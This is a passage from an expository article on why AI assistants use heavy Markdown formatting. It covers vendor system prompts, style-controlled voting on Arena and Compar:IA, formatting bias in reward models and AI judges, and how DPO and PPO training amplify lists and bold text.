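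Other instructions depend on the feature or the place where an answer appears. xAI's May 2025 release had separate prompts for the chat assistant, for the research feature DeepSearch and for Grok's replies and explanations on the social network X. Some instructions limit length instead of layout. Grok's safety instructions, as quoted in Mintlify's *What are system prompts*, call for a short refusal when a user tries to get round the rules. OpenAI's help page explains where to find the formatting setting on phones but describes no separate choice for small screens.

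The table gives the wording and source of the OpenAI instructions that bear most directly on the form of an answer.

| Where it applies | Date | Wording | Source | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed answers, clarity rule | October 2025 | "used judiciously" | Published | Formatting where it helps scanning |
| Typed answers, output rule | October 2025 | "formatted in Markdown" | Published | A technical format |
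| Voice | October 2025 | "concise and conversational" | Published | Less structure and detail |
| ChatGPT, "more" setting | Since December 2025 | "Use more markdown" | Published | More formatting |
| ChatGPT, "less" setting | Since December 2025 | "rely more on paragraphs" | Published | Less formatting |
| Study mode | July 2025 | "don't ever send essay-length responses" | Extracted, repeated with the same result | Short turns and few emoji |
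| GPT-5 through the API | August 2025 | "parsed by code or displayed" | Extracted, partly corroborated | Output that suits other software |

Even the model can differ between surfaces. Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ordinary chat. If this version uses fewer lists than the model of the same name does elsewhere, the prompt may not be the reason.

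### Requests for more formatting

If every assistant used too much formatting unless its prompt limited it, companies would have little reason to ask for more. OpenAI's setting shows that the company expects some users to find the default too plain and others to find it too heavily formatted, so the setting can't establish whether the default is right for most people.

Requests for formatting also make heavily formatted answers harder to explain. A model that writes headers because its prompt or its user's settings call for them is following instructions, so its answer isn't evidence of a trained habit. OpenAI trained its models to follow the Model Spec, which made Markdown the default and listed headings and tables among the features they could use. Some of their tendency to use structure may therefore be intended by OpenAI rather than a side effect of raters preferring bullets.

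But a request for formatting doesn't mean that a model uses too little of it. The Markdown rule was in the Model Spec in October 2025 and still there in August 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant because its answers had too many bullets.

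## Do people who vote on answers prefer heavy formatting?

On websites where people compare answers from anonymous models, the answer with more lists, headers and bold text tends to win. Much of this advantage disappears once researchers control for length, because heavily formatted answers are usually longer. Studies disagree about how much remains and which kinds of formatting matter. The large studies also used answers as the models wrote them, instead of assigning formatting at random.

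### How style control works

The best known of these sites is Chatbot Arena, started by the research group LMSYS and later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor asks a question, two models answer side by side, and the visitor picks a winner before learning which models they were. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, but on a leaderboard each model gets a single score for all its answers. A regression, a statistical fit to all the votes at once, finds the scores that best predict which model won.

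A ranking built this way can't distinguish a model with better content from one with a more attractive layout. To separate the two, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four style terms to the regression in August 2024. The chance that model A beats model B becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

As before, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. The four $z$ values measure how the two answers differ in length, list items, headers and bold phrases. Each $\gamma$ is a style coefficient, the weight voters appear to give to one of these differences. The regression estimates the scores and coefficients together, so a model's score reflects the wins that the length and formatting of its answers don't explain.

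LMSYS measures each difference in proportion to the total. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two lengths, or the two counts of list items, the difference is:

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

The formula gives a difference of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments), which are almost equally long. It gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, which also differ by 20, because one is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then puts the four coefficients on the same scale by rescaling each measure so that one unit is one standard deviation, the typical spread of that difference across all the votes.

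When one answer has a list and the other has none, the proportional measure gives a difference of 1, the highest possible value, whether the list has one item or thirty. The coefficient therefore depends on which answer has more formatting, and is a poor guide to whether voters want a lot of it or only a little.

### From a coefficient to a vote

The table gives the August 2024 coefficient for each style feature and the chance of winning it implies for an answer one standard deviation ahead on that feature. These chances apply when the two models have equal scores and their answers are otherwise alike in style.

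| Feature | Coefficient, all four terms | Chance of winning | Coefficient, Markdown terms only | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | 52.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | 51.1% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | 51.4% |

Suppose A's answer has 12 list items and B's has 4. The proportional difference is 8/16, or 0.5. If the standard deviation is also 0.5, A is one unit ahead. Multiplying by the coefficient gives 0.031, which the logistic function converts to a 50.8% chance of winning. The extra bullets therefore bring A less than one additional win in 100 votes. The score difference was about thirteen times as large, 0.41, in the earlier example of raters who choose bullets 60 times out of 100. If A's answer is also one unit longer, the two terms add up to 0.280 and A's chance of winning rises to 57.0%.

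LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that Markdown effects were secondary. When it left length out of the regression, the list coefficient more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term the list coefficient picks up part of the effect of length. The increase was 0.08, about a third of the length coefficient, which is roughly what one would expect if answers one unit ahead on lists were typically also a third of a unit ahead on length. Leaving out the Markdown terms changed the length coefficient much less, from 0.249 to 0.267.

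A regression with terms for both length and lists doesn't settle which of the two voters liked. A model that starts a bulleted list may write more points than it would have in a paragraph, in which case the list has caused some of the length. The regression counts the effect of those extra points as an effect of length.

Even small coefficients moved some models a long way in the ranking, because a model's formatting habits affect every vote it takes part in and the scores in the middle of the table were close together. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, rose from 16th to 10th with all four terms, while OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first in every version of the ranking.

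Markdown mattered more than length for Opus, which rose to 8th with only the Markdown terms and to 14th with only the length term. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose, from 6th to 4th, with only the Markdown terms. Both models seem to have used less Markdown than the rivals they met and lost votes as a result. Three months later, Anthropic added a ban on unrequested lists to its app's prompt for a newer version of Sonnet 3.5. It can't have been following the preferences of Arena's voters, though it may still have thought its model used too many lists.

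### Newer coefficients

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to Arena's regression. A Google model sorted the tone of each conversation into five levels from very negative to very positive. The Markdown coefficients stayed small, and the coefficient for a very positive tone (0.0285) was close to the one for headers (0.0290). Emoji made almost no difference (-0.0039). Two models with a strong emotional style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the adjusted ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which used votes up to July 2025, described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

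The newest estimates that use the same method come from a much smaller site. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and to a website voted on the results in October 2026. The agents then used those votes to improve their models, and people voted again. The table shows these coefficients beside Arena's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

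| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first stage | RSI Arena, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (-0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | -0.007 (-0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (-0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | -0.007 (-0.162 to 0.164) |

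The list coefficients are seven to nine times Arena's 2024 figure. In the first stage, being one unit ahead on lists would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. But the estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the bold coefficient fell from 0.223 to nothing between two stages in the same month. The models were also unusual. In the first stage, half of one model's answers were 61 tokens or shorter, so voters may have preferred the answer with a list because it was the one that dealt with the question. That model wrote much longer answers in the second stage, where lists still had a clear advantage. RSI Arena is therefore reasonable evidence that lists can matter more than the 2024 figures suggest, but not that public taste has changed since then.

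*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a much larger study, analysed 137,113 votes in French on 116 models from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Its style terms use the plain difference in counts instead of the proportional one, so thirty list items against none weighs much more than one against none. This method suits a question about heavy formatting, but it differs from Arena's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

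Among the voters Zilinskas and colleagues studied, bold text had the strongest association with winning. When the regression included only formatting, an answer that exceeded its rival by one standard deviation in bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to about 54%. The increase was 9.1% for headers and 6.6% for lists. After the researchers added length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increases fell to 11.0% for bold, 6.8% for headers and 1.7% for lists, and the figure for lists was too small to distinguish from zero.

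In a reanalysis of 2025 Arena votes by the blogger Liu (2026), word count was the strongest predictor of a win, followed by bold text and paragraph structure, and additional bullets slightly reduced the chance of winning. Lists therefore improved an answer's chances in RSI Arena, were roughly neutral in the full French analysis and slightly lowered its chances in Liu's. Models tend to use lists, headers and bold text in the same answers, so their effects are hard to separate. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the estimates for headers and lists each fell by about 60% when the regression included all five formatting features together. The votes are much stronger evidence of a preference for formatted answers in general than of a preference for bullet points.

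The French adjustment can still change rankings a lot. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked 47th by raw votes and 1st after the site's adjustment for length and formatting. Mistral Medium 2508, from a French company, fell from 2nd to 28th.

### SEAL Showdown

People who visit a site to compare models may not vote as they would in ordinary use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard designed with this in mind. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has a chat app in which registered users talk to whichever model they like. The app occasionally invites them to compare two answers, one from the model they are using and one from a rival, with both names hidden. Users can decline before seeing either answer. If they vote, the conversation continues from the answer they chose.

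The voters had a median age of 31 and 89% had a college degree, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They did live on every inhabited continent, and most took part in three comparisons or fewer. Their questions were mainly conversational, and about 12% involved coding.

Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, loading time and the total number of Markdown elements, without separating lists from headers or bold. It found that users preferred longer and more richly formatted answers, but it gave no coefficient for Markdown, so readers have to judge the effect from changes in rank. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the most informative case. Through the API, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini often answered without Markdown. Scale AI did not ask the models to format their output and showed it to users unchanged.

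o3 ranked 9th of 13 by unadjusted votes. It rose to 5th with the Markdown adjustment alone, which suggests that it had lost votes because its answers were plain. It was 9th again with all the adjustments together, because those for length and loading time lowered its rank. The Markdown adjustment also improved o4-mini's score, but its rank stayed at 12th.

The o3 result is evidence that people dislike too little formatting, which is different from preferring heavy formatting. A long answer without headings or lists can be tiring to read on a screen. A voter who votes against it may be happy with two headers and a short list.

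A different kind of study offers similar evidence. *Generative UI* (2026), a paper on models that build a custom web page for each question, describes Markdown as much easier for people to take in than raw text. Wizwand's *User Preference on LMArena*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists figures that appear to come from the same study, in which raters chose the Markdown answer over plain text 81.1% of the time and the plain text 1.1% of the time. Such a lopsided result would leave little doubt that people want some formatting, but it would not show whether they prefer heavy formatting to light formatting.

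### Formatting that travels with quality

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. The regression gives each model its own score, which accounts for the possibility that better models format more, but not for differences between answers from the same model. A model may write a full, organized answer on a subject it handles well and two vague sentences on one it doesn't. Refusals are usually brief and without headers, and they often lose. When the formatted answer wins in these cases, it might also have won without the formatting.

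Scale AI found in a regression that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, and Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought. It also accepts that the regression may have left out another factor that accompanies slow answers, and the same doubt applies to its finding on Markdown.

Liu tried to control for quality by looking only at pairs of models with nearly equal win rates. If style predicted wins only because better models used it, it should stop predicting the winner in these pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions for these pairs scored 0.53 when based on which models were competing and 0.585 when based on length, formatting and tone. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models goes too far, because two models can be equal on average and still differ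 on a given question. The model that knows more about the topic may also write the longer and better organized answer.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the site's ranking with outside tests of ability, including science, mathematics and programming. With formatting controlled, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of capabilities fell from 0.717 to 0.703. Its correlations with the six other tests also fell slightly, although none of these changes was statistically clear. If voters' taste for formatting were only a bias, removing its influence should have raised the correlations. This is some evidence against treating formatting as mere decoration, but it is weak, because each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models and a mathematics test doesn't measure whether an explanation is easy to follow.

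Arena has become less inclined to treat style as an error. Its style-adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. But in July 2026, when Arena introduced a ranking that includes factual accuracy, it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because chat depends on communicating well. It is more concerned that an attractive answer can hide mistakes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that style control addresses this indirectly, by adjusting for presentation, while the new ranking relies on checking the claims themselves. Arena checked more than two million claims and found only a weak positive correlation between voters' preferences and accuracy, so votes are a poor guide to whether an answer is right, with or without formatting.

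### What experiments on readers can add

Researchers could separate the effect of layout from that of content by showing voters the same answer, word for word, as paragraphs and as bullets, in random order. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials on length and Markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending a randomized experiment as the next step.

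Even that experiment would measure only whether people like the formatting, not whether it helps them. Educational psychologists have for years tested whether people learn better from material with signals such as headings, emphasized words and pointers to important parts of a picture. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and others, cited by Zilinskas and colleagues, combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, signals helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. They also reduced the mental effort people reported and drew their eyes to the relevant parts.

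This is the best evidence that some of the preference for formatting is deserved. The benefit didn't depend on how much learners already knew about the subject.

The findings apply only partly to chat answers. A signal works by making a few things stand out, which bold can't do when it appears in every line. The meta-analysis also pools several kinds of signal and doesn't compare bullet points with paragraphs, the comparison that Anthropic's rules on reports and explanations depend on. A useful test would give people the same explanation in both forms, then ask them to recall facts from it and explain why one thing led to another.

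### Different tasks and different readers

The French votes allow a rough comparison between tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening questions into tasks by keyword, a method they had not validated, and estimated the effect of each kind of formatting within each task. These estimates don't adjust for length.

| Task | Votes | Change in odds, bold | Change in odds, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
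| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +14.4%* |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +3.8% |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +2.5% |
| Summarizing | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +2.0% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | -1.6% |
| Translation | 2,451 | -11.8% | +12.1% |

An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero. Among these tasks, lists had a clear advantage only in explanations, where Anthropic's prompts banned them for much of 2026. Some of that advantage was probably due to length, as it was in the study's overall figures. For advice, where the Sonnet 3.7 prompt told Claude not to use lists, voters showed no detectable preference for lists but a strong preference for bold text. A company that wanted to please these voters would have allowed lists in explanations and encouraged bold text in advice.

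Bold also mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single question, using one standard deviation more bold than the other model raised a model's odds of winning by 30.1%. After two or more questions, it raised them by only 7.4%. People may rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by, and rely on it less once they have seen how each model handles a correction. But people chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have been about different things. If the first explanation is right, votes on a site where most people vote after one answer exaggerate how much formatting matters to someone who uses an assistant all day.

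How much formatting can influence votes also depends on what people are using the model for. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025 after noticing that style had different effects on answers based on web searches than on ordinary chat. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares sets of human votes, measured how often the two answers in a pair differ in a given trait. Structured formatting scored 0.71 in general arena data but only 0.20 in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics. Bold and italics scored 0.60 and 0.02. Because the two answers rarely differ in formatting in conversations like those in PRISM, voters can seldom choose by it. None of these collections separates out votes from the grieving or lonely users whom Anthropic's rule on personal chats is meant for, and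 a person testing two anonymous models is unlikely to be grieving or lonely.

Individual voters may differ even more than tasks do. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) built a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a person's own ranking and the overall one was 0.04 (practically none) with the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo, a simpler rating system from chess. Gârbacea and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users. Some of the mismatch is surely noise, since these people had asked an average of only 59 different questions, and rankings of about 20 models from so few votes would differ by chance even if everyone had the same taste. The study also doesn't isolate formatting, so it doesn't show how many people dislike bullet points.

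An average can completely hide such people. Suppose half the voters choose the bulleted version of an answer 60% of the time, and the other half choose it 40% of the time. Overall, voters choose it half the time, so the list coefficient is zero even though both groups have a preference. Researchers could detect the two groups by following the same people over many votes, but Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't try this because the French data have no user identifiers.

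## Do reward models and AI judges prefer formatting, and does training pass this on?

Many reward models and AI judges choose formatted text far more consistently than Arena's voters do. Lists and bold text had little effect on those voters' choices once LMSYS controlled for length. In experiments on open models, training on such a grader's choices made assistants use far more lists and bold text. But the models already used some of that formatting, and none of the experiments examined the private reward models behind commercial assistants.

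### Formatting in preference data

*From Lists to Emojis* traces formatting from the preference data, through the reward model, to the finished assistant. The researchers first counted formatting patterns in four collections of paired answers. One contains votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers in two others, AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own, while UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, all scored by GPT-4. The fourth collection merges several public datasets, and developers have used it to train strong open reward models.

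Both the voters and GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers, and answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks or an opening such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger, and it also favoured emoji and links, which the voters did not. The answers that voters chose on Arena averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for those they rejected. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. The two collections contain different questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference between the voters and GPT-4.

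The pattern was weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the average score determined which answer counted as preferred. The researchers suggest that formatting affects these scores less than it affects a general judgment of which answer is better. If so, how strongly a reward model favors formatting depends partly on what the developer asked the raters.

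### Pairs that differ only in formatting

The researchers separated layout from content by taking answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and removing only that pattern. For each pattern, they built 200 pairs of original and edited answers from seven open models' responses to Arena prompts, and gave them to seven graders. A grader with no preference about formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time, counting a tie as half a win. With 200 pairs, chance would rarely move the result more than seven percentage points from 50%.

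| Grader | Type | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | AI judge | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model with separate scores for several qualities | 98% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model | Model trained to compare two answers | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | Ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX, retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% |
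| Zephyr | Chat model used as a grader | 37.5% | 50% |

The list results for two of the graders are less certain than the rest, because a more detailed tally in the same paper implies different figures, 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

Most graders strongly favoured bold, but they differed on lists. ArmoRM chose bold almost every time and was neutral on lists. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, usually chose the version without bold. Retraining FsfairX to produce OffsetBias lowered the win rate for bold by 18 points and raised the win rate for lists by 15.5. Reducing some biases can therefore strengthen another, so a developer's statement that it has debiased a reward model is weak evidence of how that model treats lists.

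These win rates measure how consistently a grader prefers formatting, not how strongly. An ordinary reward model gives each answer an exact numerical score, so ties almost never occur. If bold text added just 0.01 to every score, the bold version would win all 200 comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose it only 50.25% of the time. A bonus that small would decide only between answers that are otherwise almost equal. ArmoRM's 98% is therefore not comparable with the modest advantage that bold text had among voters.

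### Newer AI judges and two human readers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges between April and June 2025 on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first answer would cancel out. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. A score of +1 means the judge always chose Markdown, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

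| Grader | Bias score, all topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing | Chose Markdown in a 30-pair subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | -0.45 | 53% |
| Two human readers | – | – | – | 57% |

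Style bias was larger than any preference for the first answer, which never exceeded 0.04, and it varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for mathematics and had no overall preference in creative writing, while GPT-4o favoured prose for stories. Each topic score comes from only 20 comparisons, but some of the judges' preference may be justified, because headers and numbered steps are more useful in a calculation than in a story.

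Soumik added the human readers to test that possibility. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, much less often than four of the five judges, and Soumik concludes that those four are biased. The sample was very small, with two annotators, one of them Soumik, judging the same 30 pairs. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. A third volunteer picked the first answer every time, and Soumik excluded those results.

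Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points either way. Even at 70%, the top of that range, people would choose Markdown less often than the Gemini models and Claude did, and only slightly less often than Llama, at 73%. The margin treats the 60 verdicts as independent and doesn't account for how much other readers would differ from these two. The much higher figure on Wizwand's page suggests that some groups like Markdown far more. GPT-4o's results show that an AI judge need not have a strong preference for Markdown.

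The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its score. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49.

### When the formatted answer is worse

An AI judge's preference for formatting can outweigh its preference for one answer's content over another's. In one example from *From Lists to Emojis*, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the second. When parts of the first were put in bold, GPT-4 preferred the first instead. This example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

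In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how many of each grader's correct verdicts became wrong after formatting was changed to favor the worse answer. They started from pairs of answers in which human annotators had preferred one. A language model removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. A second model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 304 pairs.

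Seven reward models each flipped between 20% and 50% of their correct verdicts. Seven general-purpose models acting as judges flipped between 12% and 42%, with Kimi K2 flipping the fewest and the small Qwen2.5-7B the most. Not every flip is due to formatting, because any rewriting can change a close verdict. One of the steadier reward models, tested on nine kinds of bias, went from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times. However, the checking step may have discarded the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive, because the checker was also an AI judge.

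RM-Bench, a test for reward models, reveals a similar weakness in them. The better answer is the more stylish one in its easy comparisons and the plainer one in its hard comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that FsfairX was right in 88% of the easy comparisons and 50% of the hard ones. A much larger reward model, INF-ORM, scored 93% and 52%, so greater size evidently didn't solve the problem.

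However, much of this effect comes from length. Correcting for length alone raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard comparisons from 50% to 80% and lowered it on the easy ones from 88% to 60%.

### How few examples can create a preference

The most direct test of cause and effect in *From Lists to Emojis* changed only the training data. The researchers started with UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer scored clearly higher than the other, and removed every example that contained the pattern under study. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list, or bold text, and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on the pairs that differ only in formatting.

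| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold wins, after adding bold pairs | List wins, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These raised the list win rate from 51% to 77.5%. The first 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, accounted for most of the increase.

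So few pairs can have such an effect because the researchers made the list the only difference between the two answers in each added pair. The reward model can predict the choice only by learning to score lists higher. In an ordinary pair, the preferred answer may be more accurate, clearer and longer, and the model can predict the choice from any of these. The researchers built the test pairs the same way as the added ones, which makes the result look as strong as possible. Real raters don't produce pairs that differ only in a list, and a dataset in which 0.7% more of the winning answers happen to have lists wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

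The reward model with no added pairs still chose bold 57.5% of the time, slightly more than chance would explain, even though its preference data contained no bold text. The researchers built it on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that was already a chat model. The preference may have come from that chat model, in which case cleaning the preference data can't fully remove a bias.

### From the reward model to the assistant

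The researchers next used their reward models to train assistants with two standard methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Here the assistant wrote five answers to each prompt, and the pair consisted of the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. In PPO, the assistant keeps writing new answers during training and is adjusted directly based on the score of each one.

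Their first assistant was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned for chat and which used bold text and lists heavily. Those habits could have come from any earlier stage of training. DPO increased the use of both with all four reward models, including the one trained without any added formatting pairs.

The second experiment used a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained only on sample answers, with no preference training. The next table shows how this model changed as it was trained with a reward model that had itself been trained on added pairs for both bold and lists. The last two rows show models that other teams had trained from the same starting point with their own, larger sets of preference data. The final column gives scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

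| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.37% | 26.96% | 76.9 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 |
| Another team's DPO in rounds | 41.5% | 48.74% | 82.1 |
| Another team's PPO | 7.85% | 57.44% | 74.1 |

Preference training roughly doubled the use of lists and made bold text common, when it had been almost absent before. The models in the last two rows changed just as much, even though their teams had not set out to create a formatting bias. But those teams used different preference data, so we can't tell from the table which property of the data caused the change.

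Training in three rounds increased formatting bias more than training once on the same 60,000 prompts. After each round, the updated assistant wrote new answers, which already contained more formatting, and the reward model chose among them. After the first round, on 20,000 prompts, the assistant was about as biased as the one-round model was after all 60,000, so the extra formatting came more from repeating the cycle than from the amount of data.

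A reward model can also increase formatting without any training of the assistant, by changing which answers are selected. In best-of-n sampling, an assistant writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The researchers tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the reward model biased towards both patterns. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

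### Why training amplifies a small preference

Choosing the best of several answers magnifies a reward model's small bonus for formatting. Suppose a model writes a list in 27% of its answers to some question, and five of its answers are about equally good. The chance that at least one of them contains a list is $1-0.73^5$, or 79%. A reward model with even a tiny bonus for lists would then prefer an answer with a list 79% of the time, and the answer it rejected would almost always have no list. DPO trains the model on these highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. In practice the effect is smaller, because answers differ in quality and because some questions nearly always get a list while others never do.

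The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this growth, but a weak penalty allows a lot of it. The usual training goal is the average score minus this penalty, multiplied by a weight $\eta$. If a list adds $b$ to an answer's score and the answers are otherwise equal, the goal is best met when the share of answers with lists changes from $p$ to $p'$ as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{b/\eta}$$

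If raters choose bullets 60 times out of 100, $b$ is about 0.41. A model that starts with lists in 27% of its answers would then end at about 36% with a strong penalty ($\eta=1$), and at about 96% with $\eta=0.1$, the weight used in the DPO experiments. Training normally stops well before these theoretical end points. In the experiments, lists reached between 45% and 57% of answers.

Formatting also increases quickly because it is easier to change than quality. A model can add bold text to an answer on any subject with a few asterisks, but making the answer more accurate may require knowledge or reasoning ability that it doesn't have. The GSM8K scores fit this explanation. After three rounds of DPO, the assistant used bold about 70 times as often as before, while its mathematics score rose by less than four points, and with PPO the score fell.

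### Formatting from earlier training

In the second experiment, the model already used lists in 27% of its answers before preference training, so that tendency must have come from its pretraining text or from the sample answers. In this one model, preference training roughly doubled the share of answers with lists and accounted for nearly all of the bold text, which the model had hardly used before.

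A formatting habit that appears at the imitation stage can still come from raters' preferences. If a developer takes its sample answers from another company's chat model, the new model can copy formatting that preference training had encouraged in the old one.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found the opposite change in a small comparison between the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's chat version. On ten essay topics, the pretrained version produced 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words, and the chat version produced 5 in about 9,200. The paper's theory was that pretraining creates a tendency towards Markdown structure and later training amplifies it, but here later training reduced the visible formatting. The result shows that a chat model doesn't always format more than the model it came from. However, ten essays are a small sample, one or two heavily formatted texts could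 account for most of the 28 features, and essays call for prose anyway. The comparison also covers all of Meta's training after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed two other open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the separate stages of training, from pretraining onwards. The conventions that distinguish one model's answers from another's emerged when the developers trained on sample answers. Preference training then changed some of these conventions, and later stages widened some differences in formatting and narrowed others. This is evidence that sample answers are a major source of a model's style. But the study measures how much models differ from each other, so a stage that added the same number of lists to both models' answers would not stand out.

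Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 recent models on 279 open-ended prompts, after removing any instructions about format. On their measure of header use, two answers from different models were on average five times as far apart as two answers from the same model (0.40 against 0.08). Models were more alike in their use of lists, where the distance was only about twice as large (0.16 against 0.07). If raters everywhere liked headers and training passed this on equally, models should differ less in how they use them. The developers' own data and choices evidently have a large influence on headers.

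### Removing formatting bias from reward models

The simplest remedy is to delete preference pairs that contain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, this brought the win rates for bold and lists close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat and from 85.1% to 81.4% on reasoning.

A better method gives each answer two scores, one for quality ($q$) and one for formatting ($f$). Their sum has to predict the rater's choice:

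$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A+f_A-q_B-f_B)}}$$

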